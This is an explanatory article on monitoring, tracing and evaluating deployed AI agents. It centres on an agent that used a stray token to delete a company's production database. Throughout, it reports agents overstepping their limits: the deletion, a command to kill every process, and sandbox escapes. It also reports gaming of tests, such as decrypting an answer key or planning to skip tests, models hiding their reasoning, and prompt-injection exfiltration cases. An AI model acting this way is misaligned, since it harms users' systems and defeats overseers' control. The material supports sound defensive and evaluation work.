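# Runtime monitoring and human override of deployed AI agents

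## How a deployed agent acts and where it can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The actions are ordinary computer operations, such as running a shell command, making a web request or changing a database. The software around the model, called the runtime, carries them out. Runtime monitoring means recording and checking these actions while the agent works. Human override means a person refuses, corrects, pauses, shuts down or reverses what the agent does. Both matter more as companies let agents work on live systems for hours with little supervision, because a wrong action can then do damage before anyone looks at it.

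### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential failed to match. The agent searched for another credential and found an API token, a string that authorises requests to an online service, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single request to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. *How to manage AI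 agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. He blamed Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that narrower tokens did exist but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The backups disappeared along with the volume, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway also had separate off-site backups. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive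 contacting Crane.

The agent had standing instructions against destructive commands, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked it afterwards what had happened, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is also model output, so it is weak evidence about what led to the deletion.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and Anthropic's developer documentation describes nearly the same cycle for its own coding agent, Claude Code:

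1. The runtime assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model receives the prompt and returns output, which is either a final answer or a request for an action.
3. A request for an action names a tool and supplies the details, such as the shell tool and a command that lists files. At this stage nothing has happened yet.
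4. The runtime executes the action.
5. The runtime adds the result to the prompt, whether it is the text of a file or an error message.
6. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer that requests no action.

Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, which now pass. It ends with a plain message saying so. A larger job can chain dozens of actions or, according to Bolin, hundreds.

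A model on its own can only produce text, so every effect on the world passes through step 4 of the loop, which is software that people wrote and can change. Instructions and results go into the same prompt, so a sentence from a web page appears alongside the user's request. A standing rule is also just text for the model to take into account. When a run grows too long for the model's input limit, the runtime replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost.

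### Where something can intervene

The earliest place to check an agent is in what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code scans files, web pages and other results before they reach the model, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the model. The scan has to run live because, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, once planted text has made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. A scanner would have found nothing at PocketOS, because nobody had planted any text. Keeping the token away from the agent would have worked, because Railway would have rejected a request without a valid credential.

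The agent's proposed action can be checked next, between steps 3 and 4. A developer can insert code there that allows the action, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person, as Anthropic documents for Claude Code. A policy check, which tests a proposed action against stated rules, could have blocked every request to delete a volume. An approval prompt, which requires a person to allow one action before it runs, might also have worked, but less reliably. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production, so someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. People also pay less attention as they receive more prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. A thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three settings: run commands in an isolated environment, ask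 every time, or run everything. Crane did not write which setting PocketOS used, so his account doesn't show whether Cursor asked anyone for approval.

A check can stop only the actions that reach it. The share of actions that reach it is its coverage, which is often lower than it looks. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check attached to one tool does not run when the agent gets the same effect through another. Bolin says that Codex's built-in restrictions apply only to the shell tool Codex supplies, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own.

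Once an action has run, the runtime can record the result or raise an alarm, but it can no longer block the action. Whether the damage can be repaired depends on the system the agent acted on. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API, the route that programs use. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer who had lost a volume on April 13. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. With that delay in place on April 24, Crane would still have had an outage, but he could have ended it himself in minutes.

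Finally, a monitor can watch the whole run, meaning the full sequence of steps on one task. A monitor is a program or model that can raise an alert or pause the run. At PocketOS, the agent searched for credentials in files unrelated to its task before the deletion, and a monitor might have paused it there. An alert to a person would probably have come too late. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer at the time and began to grasp what had happened when texts arrived about systems going down. Runtimes can also cap the number of steps or the money spent on a run, but this does little against a disaster that takes a single request.

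The narrow token and the delayed deletion look like the most dependable of these remedies, because neither needs a person or a model to recognise the danger in time. A narrow token limits what the agent can reach. A sandbox does this more generally, by restricting which files, networks and programs the agent can use. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, confines its writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84 percent, because work inside the sandbox needs no permission.

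In a test inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions, one of which was to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the user wanted the action would not have flagged it. Only a barrier around the credentials or the network would have helped. Sandboxes can also leak data. In a separate case reported to Anthropic, data left through a destination that the sandbox had to permit for the product to work.

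### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic groups the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action into four categories. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal further than the user would approve. Asked to "clean up old branches", one agent began deleting branches of code on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the agent reads redirect it. A project's description file might tell it to upload private documents, for example. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. It might, for example, switch off logging so that it can continue a project nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote that it does not currently see misaligned models acting this way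 in practice, though it evaluates every model for misalignment before release.

The PocketOS deletion seems to combine two of the four. The agent was overeager in using a stray credential to delete something unasked, and if its later text is accurate, it also wrongly treated the deletion as confined to staging.

The line between overeagerness and misalignment is less clear than the list suggests. Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Both actions served the assigned task in a narrow sense, and an observer who saw only the actions could not always tell which label fits. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to block an action, since a block works regardless, but it matters when choosing other defences. Scanning what the agent reads does nothing about overeagerness, and clearer instructions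 from the user do little against an attacker.

### Two kinds of error

A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its recall is the share that it catches. Anthropic measured both error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions. The false positive rate was 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions by employees. The check missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions, which gives a false negative rate of 17 percent and a recall of 83 percent. Because this sample was small, the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

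The two rates have different denominators and harmful actions are rare, so a check with a false positive rate below half a percent can still block mostly harmless actions. Given 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, a check with Anthropic's rates would block 40 harmless actions and about 8 harmful ones, so five out of six blocks would stop harmless work. A more lenient check would interrupt less of that work but let more harmful actions through.

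The right balance depends mostly on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose that an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, that blocking a harmless action causes a loss *C* in wasted time, and that allowing a harmful one causes a loss *H*. Blocking gives the smaller average loss when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the harm can be undone and *H* is ten times *C*, the check should block the action when *p* is above about 9 percent. If the harm is permanent and *H* is ten thousand times *C*, the threshold falls to about 0.01 percent. So it makes sense to let a reversible action run and inspect it afterwards, provided that somebody notices a problem while it can still be undone. For example, Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review because version control makes those edits easy to inspect later. An irreversible action needs its check beforehand,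 even if that causes many false alarms.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three factors to judge how much checking an agent needs: the stakes, how reversible its actions are, and its affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. The paper classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines reversibility with stakes: overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

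The PocketOS incident complicates any fixed list of this kind, because the same deletion was reversible through Railway's dashboard and permanent through its API. Whether it could be undone depended on the route and on what copies existed elsewhere, and Crane was lucky in the copies he had. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

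### Testing before release and checking during use

When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests that developers run on a model or an agent, typically before release. Railway's evals had not stopped another company's agent from using a token with excessive permissions on an old part of the API.

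Testers can measure how often a check misses a harmful action because they plant the action and label it themselves. They can also repeat a scenario many times and try attacks that would be too risky on a live system. But they cannot know what a particular customer's files contain, and their error rates apply only to the cases they chose. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the miss rate after repairs was 7 percent. Anthropic warned against treating that figure as the rate on real work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. One Anthropic model identified the benchmark it was running on and then decrypted the answer key.

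A check during use can examine the actual command and the user's actual words, but nobody has labeled the action as harmful or safe in advance. False positives tend to be noticed because a blocked user can complain. A harmful action that the check misses may go unnoticed until somebody finds the damage, so recall is hard to measure on live work. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample contains no harmful action that everyone overlooked. If overlooked actions are also harder for an automated check to catch, the real miss rate is higher than 17 percent.

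## What monitoring has to record

When a check misses a harmful action, investigators have to work from the trace, the stored record of the run. Live monitors depend on the same record and can't use details it leaves out.

### The contents of a trace

Many tracing tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace in this format consists of spans, each of which records one step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start time, duration, inputs, outputs, errors and a pointer to the step that started it. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) studied 17 tools for observing agents and proposed further spans for reasoning, plans, tasks, evaluations and guardrails (rules that limit what an agent may do). Most tools at the time focused on prompts and model costs and recorded little about an agent's goals and plans.

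An investigator needs at least eight kinds of information:

| Item in the trace | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| User's request and standing instructions | Did the user ask for this, or did the agent go further? |
| Model's reasoning, where available | Did the agent treat the database as a test copy? |
| Proposed actions with their arguments | What did the agent attempt before a check blocked it? |
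| Executed actions and their results | Did the deletion succeed, and what did the agent learn from it? |
| Identity and credentials | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Data sources | Did the account number come from company records or from an email? |
| Approvals | Did a person allow this exact action, or only a similar one? |
| Handoffs to other agents | Which agent made the original mistake? |

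The model's reasoning is useful but weak evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the tests. It also cites a finding that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. Reasoning recorded before an action is still better than an explanation requested afterwards, like the one Crane got from his agent, because it cannot have been made up to fit the outcome.

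The trace has to contain the exact text that the runtime put in the prompt, including any summary that replaced older material, because this text can differ from what the tools returned. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its runtime does not pass on every error message. A log of the tool's full output would make the agent look careless, because it would include errors the agent never received.

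An approval record should identify what the person approved and when. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found no approvals in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The user in those runs speaks only once, at the start, and so has no chance to approve anything. In 52.5 percent of runs from a customer service benchmark with more conversation, the user gave permission before the agent changed something. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier and the state of the system before and after the action, and tying each payment approval to the exact payee and amount.

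A mistake and its visible consequence can be far apart in a trace. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent retrieves an outdated memory at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a trace help to find such a mistake. They generated 312 traces of a job in which a chain of components had to update a particular record. In 216 of them, they made one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component followed the reference and updated that record without raising an error, and a final check detected the mismatch. Five language models then had to decide whether each run had failed and which step caused the failure.

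When Zhu and Pu gave the models the full trace, the models detected nearly every failure. The best two identified the right step 97 percent of the time, and the worst did so 34 percent of the time. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none identified the right step more than 0.5 percent of the time.

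They also removed one kind of information at a time. When they removed the content of the decision, meaning the reference that the component chose, all five models scored zero. This was partly because of the test's design. Without that field, the faulty traces formed identical pairs with different causes, so even the best guessing could be expected to get only half of them right. The models did worse than that because they nearly always identified the later step, where the wrong reference took effect, as the cause. Removing the record of where references came from lowered scores by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model.

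Real failures are harder to diagnose than these synthetic ones. On 218 traces of failed runs from three existing agent systems, the same models found the decisive step in only 10 to 24 percent of cases even with the content intact, and in none with it redacted.

### Where to capture it

The agent's own software is the easiest place to log, because the runtime already handles every prompt, tool name and argument. However, this log doesn't record what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and the script's printed output, but not the files the script opened or the programs it launched. The quality of the log also depends on the software that writes it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, shows that identical workflows can leave quite different records under different frameworks and model providers, even when all use a common format.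 *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, similarly concludes that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records that companies need.

A gateway is a separate program that relays requests between an agent and its tools. It can record the full content of each request, and if it runs on another machine, the agent cannot easily alter its log. But the gateway has no access to the model's reasoning unless the runtime forwards it, and it does not record actions that bypass it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measures such gaps, which include direct network connections and tools running on the agent's own machine.

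Logging can also happen in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections. Nearly everything an agent does on its machine, including through scripts, passes through the kernel. However, Toyoda and colleagues point out that kernel records contain file paths and network addresses but no tool names, sessions or message content, and that they mix in events from unrelated programs. At PocketOS, a kernel log could have shown a process opening an unrelated file and then connecting to Railway, but not that the request deleted a volume.

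Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the model's messages with the kernel's records. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, and it works without changes to the agent:

1. One set of probes copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, where the text is still readable.
2. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections. It keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
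3. A matching program links each model response to the events that follow. It looks for events in the agent's family of processes, for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. Instructions hidden in a web page made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37 that ran from the first web request to the upload, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. Across three ordinary coding jobs, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 percent.

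The overhead is low, but a single planted attack is too little evidence to show how often the method fails, and the paper gives no false positive or false negative rate. The matching is also less certain than the paper suggests. For example, if an agent schedules an action for later, the timing no longer helps. A tool on the agent's machine also cannot record what happens on another company's servers. At PocketOS, it could have captured the model's command and the connection to Railway, but only Railway's records could show what happened to the backups.

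Handoffs between agents create another gap. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs afterwards. Passing a shared identifier with each handoff would make the logs easier to join. In a review of commercial monitoring and guardrail tools, *The CASE Framework* (2026) found that only 14 percent partially covered interactions between agents and none covered them fully.

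### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance that links each item to the activity that produced it and the person or program responsible. According to the 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, records for agents must also cover things this model does not fully capture, such as retrieved passages, memories and messages from other agents.

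Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the point with two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays the account listed for that supplier in the transaction history. In the second, an email contains a planted instruction to pay an outstanding difference, and the account number appears only in that email. The source of the account number shows which payment is safe, but the payment command does not, because it has the same form in both runs.

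Provenance records can be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues first treated an account as known if it had appeared earlier in what looked like account data. After they planted misleading text in the agent's inputs, 94 percent of the banking runs this rule had flagged passed as safe. They then required each trusted value to come from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. This defeated the planted text and did not change the results on the original runs.

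Tracing an account number is relatively easy because the agent copies it exactly. A decision based on ten documents is much harder to trace, since the model takes in the whole prompt at once and the log cannot show which sentence mattered. An action can also be unsafe even when its source is trusted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incident reports, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from an authenticated user. In Anthropic's test with the tricked employee, for example, the provenance record would have correctly named the employee as the source.

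### How closely to watch an agent

Few operators can record everything for every agent. Partnership on AI's three factors (stakes, reversibility and affordances) can help them decide which agents need the most attention.

A scheduling agent that uses one calendar tool and keeps no memory between sessions has limited affordances, and the framework lists scheduling as low stakes. Moving a meeting is usually easy to undo, so it should be enough to log each change with the request behind it and look into complaints afterwards. The agent needs closer monitoring if it also sends invitations, which it cannot take back. Letting it search email for free times would also raise the stakes, since it could then read sensitive personal information.

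A payments agent has high stakes and irreversible actions because it handles financial data and moves money. Restricting it to fixed tools reduces its affordances but doesn't change the stakes or the irreversibility. It needs a check before every transfer, and its trace should include the source of the account number, the credential used, and the approval for that payee and amount. If the runtime can't write this record, it should hold the transfer.

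The categories are coarse. A two-dollar refund and a company's monthly payroll are both financial transactions, so the operator still has to decide which amounts justify a delay or a person's time.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical, though they give no figure. Other companies would also hold some of the data and not share it.

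Part of the storage problem comes from the agent loop, which sends the whole prompt back to the model at every step. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words, the run contains 100,000 words of new text, but a log that saves the full prompt each time holds about five million. Saving only the additions avoids most of this repetition, as long as the log also records when the runtime shortens or replaces older material.

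Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more detailed logs for riskier agents, citing network security, where operators may record only one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for measuring traffic, but it would probably have missed the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request. It seems safer to record every action that changes something and record less of the rest.

A full trace also contains whatever the agent read, which at the bank includes clients' credit histories. A coding agent's trace shows an employee's questions, mistakes and working hours, which a manager could use for purposes unrelated to safety. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to include, from the start, rules on what gets logged, who can read it and how long it is kept. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from the more detailed records that companies should keep and give to investigators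 on request.

Credentials in logs are a more immediate danger. A complete trace of the PocketOS run would have contained the API token at least twice, once in the file the agent read and once in the request it sent. Anyone who could read the trace could have used the token. AgentSight creates the same risk because it copies messages in readable form.

Redacting all content would remove the secrets but also most of the trace's value. When Zhu and Pu did this, the models still detected most failures but almost never found the cause. A better option is to replace each secret with a label that always stands for the same credential. An investigator could then see that the agent had used a token from an unrelated file, but a thief who stole the log could not use the label. This works only if the logging software recognises the secret, which is hardest when a token is in a file where nobody expects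 one.

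## How to score an agent on live work

A trace records what an agent did, but someone still has to decide whether the work was good. Live tasks rarely come with known correct answers, so the operator has to choose what to measure and how to judge it.

### What to measure

Task success depends on the state of the world, not on the agent's final message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Success should also be repeatable. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, five times on each of 50 simulated airline tasks. It succeeded in 29.6 percent of runs, but all five times on only 8 percent of the tasks.

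The operator also needs to know whether the agent followed the rules during the task and what else it changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that ran into stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it could on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had worked, a score based only on the assigned task might not have shown the damage.

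An agent can have technical permission to take an action without being authorised to take it. At PocketOS, the token permitted the deletion, but nobody had asked for it. Company policy can also forbid an action that the user did ask for. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers cases in which the deciding facts, such as who a recipient is or what a document is for, do not appear in anything the agent has read. Someone scoring the trace needs the company's records to judge these cases.

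Cost includes people's time as well as the bill for the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and reported that more than half of its agents' successes over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents completed 35 percent of such tasks unaided in October, up from 13 percent in March. An operator has to repeat all these measurements, because the agent and its work both change.

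### A correct result and a broken rule

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. In the example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer gives a reservation number and says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The database ends up correct if the customer told the truth, but if the next customer lies, the same behaviour produces a cancellation that the policy forbids.

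Rabinovich and colleagues looked for runs in which an agent reached the correct final state without making a required check. They turned the policy into code. For each change an agent made, they ran the code to see which facts the agent had to look up, then searched the earlier trace for a lookup that supplied them. Across six models, 8 to 17 percent of the runs that changed data reached the correct final state without a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of runs. On 40 retail tasks, 35 to 47 percent of the changes in otherwise successful runs lacked a required lookup, depending on which of two safeguards the agent had.

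Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents often find valid routes the test's designers did not expect. This is sensible for writing code, where the order of steps seldom matters, but less convincing for a check meant to catch dishonest customers. Rabinovich and colleagues partly address Anthropic's concern by accepting any lookup that supplies the same fact, but this is hard to automate. Every near miss flagged by one model's search code was real, while about 60 percent of the flags from another model's code were false alarms because it overlooked equivalent lookups.

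### What each scoring method can detect

Comparing final states means checking the data after a run against the data a correct run would leave. This detects errors that give no other sign. In 78 percent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, because the airline's tools carry out well-formed requests even when the policy forbids them. The comparison doesn't show which steps the agent took, and it depends on the answer key. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simulated customer who cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure because the key required the text "1628". On live work, a company can at least search its database for states that should never occur, such as two refunds for one booking.

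Rule checks on the trace test whether the agent took the required steps and avoided the forbidden ones. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents a tool that extracts such rules from the agent's instructions. These checks are well suited to catching skipped steps, which caused 76 percent of compliance failures in *MANTRA* (2026), while steps in the wrong order were rare. Rule checks need little compute and give the same answer every time, but they miss violations of unwritten rules and can't assess whether an explanation was clear.

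An AI judge is a language model that reads a finished run and returns a verdict. It can assess free text and costs much less than a person. OpenAI uses one to estimate how often its researchers' agents succeed. Its published success rates leave out sessions with uncertain outcomes, so they are too high if failures are harder to confirm than successes.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it receives and what it is told to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these runs, depending on the type. It flagged the original correct runs just as often, because the text it received was identical, so its flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults. When told to check each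 step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The scoring system also has to report what the judge finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automated pass-or-fail result showed none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. These scores did not affect the pass-or-fail result, which changed only when the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed test. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were right, so many may have been false alarms.

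User corrections, such as refusals and complaints, come from people who know what they wanted, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Anthropic warns that such feedback is sparse, skews toward severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. It also misses errors in the user's favour, since a customer who gets a refund that policy forbids has no reason to complain.

Human reviewers can notice failures that no rule or scoring form mentions, but they are slow and can read only a small sample. They also miss failures. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

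### The tau2-bench study

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applied several of these methods to the same runs. Two agents, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each agent attempted each task three times under four conditions, one without safeguards and three with increasingly strict gates, which review a change before the agent makes it. This produced 2,160 runs, and four evaluators scored each one:

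- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls.
- A second version of this judge also received the company's policy.
- The "boundary evaluator", a simple rule that uses no model, compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

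Two people also labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone.

When the judge scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of runs. It was far more lenient than the benchmark's scoring, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark's scoring failed and failing only 17 of the rest. The boundary evaluator agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 76.1 percent of runs and with the judge on 78.2 percent.

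The human labels suggest that most of this leniency was error. In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. In one typical case, it cancelled an ineligible reservation and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 runs, with or without the policy. It had received shortened versions of long conversations, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol:

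| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 58% |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 | 77% |
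| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 82% |

The stronger judge was better, but when its prompt included the policy, it marked most of the correct runs as failures. The boundary evaluator missed 29 wrong decisions. In 25 of them, the task did call for a change, but the agent got its content or timing wrong. None of the four original evaluators judged policy compliance better than a rule that calls every run compliant, which would have matched the human labels 69 percent of the time. Those labels are uncertain. The two human labelers at first agreed about compliance in 65 percent of runs, and in 74 percent after clarifying the criteria.

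The comparison also favours the boundary evaluator because it used the answer key to determine whether a change was due. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. But whether a cancellation is due depends on the booking, so the company would need a rule that looks up the date, fare and insurance. The results for judges come from one company's models and only 11 forbidden changes. Im's judges gave one verdict on each run as a whole, and Mohammadi's result suggests that asking them to check each step might help.

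The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1 percent of runs without gates. In two retail runs that Im traced, the gates rejected legitimate changes because the reviewing model received an abridged record. In one, the software had cut each message to 800 characters, and the order's status was at character 950. The AI judge passed both runs, although the customers did not get those changes.

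### How many runs to review

If a share *p* of runs contains a serious violation and reviewers read *n* runs at random, the probability that they read at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation and reviewers read 300, this probability is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. They would need to read about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one in 300 runs falls to 14 percent.

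A clean review is weak evidence because finding no violations in 300 random runs rules out only violation rates above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Reviewers can find more violations by also reading runs that a monitor or a user has flagged. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, and a monitor flags 50, of which eight contain violations. Reading those 50 finds all eight, while reading 50 at random would probably find none. But the 16 percent rate among flagged runs is a poor estimate of the overall rate, because the monitor picked out suspicious runs. Flagged runs also contain only the kinds of violation that the monitor detects or users object to, so a team that studies only those runs won't learn to catch other kinds.

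The random sample helps estimate how many violations the monitor missed. Suppose reviewers also read 300 of the 9,950 unflagged runs and find one violation. Each run in that sample stands for about 33 unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 8 + 33 = 41 violations, or 0.4 percent of all runs. Pooling the two groups without weighting would overstate the rate at nine in 350, or 2.6 percent. The estimate suggests that the monitor caught only about a fifth of the violations, but this is very rough because one finding in 300 is compatible with anything from one to about 180 violations among the unflagged runs. Im used the same kind of weighting to make 120 labelled runs represent all 2,160.

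If reviewers have measured an automated evaluator's errors, they can correct the rate it reports. If it flags a share *q* of runs, with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the true share of bad runs is (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an evaluator with a recall of 20 percent and no false positives flags 10 percent of runs, so the true share is 50 percent. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it would be 33 percent. If the evaluator flags nothing, as happened with the ordering agent, only independent review can recover the true rate.

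### When old scores stop applying

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour, or in the work it receives, that makes earlier scores outdated. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

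Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to be brief, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop. Small drops are easy to mistake for chance, and a team needs about 1,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success from 90 to 87 percent. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests whenever it changes these standing instructions, and has committed to releasing riskier changes gradually.

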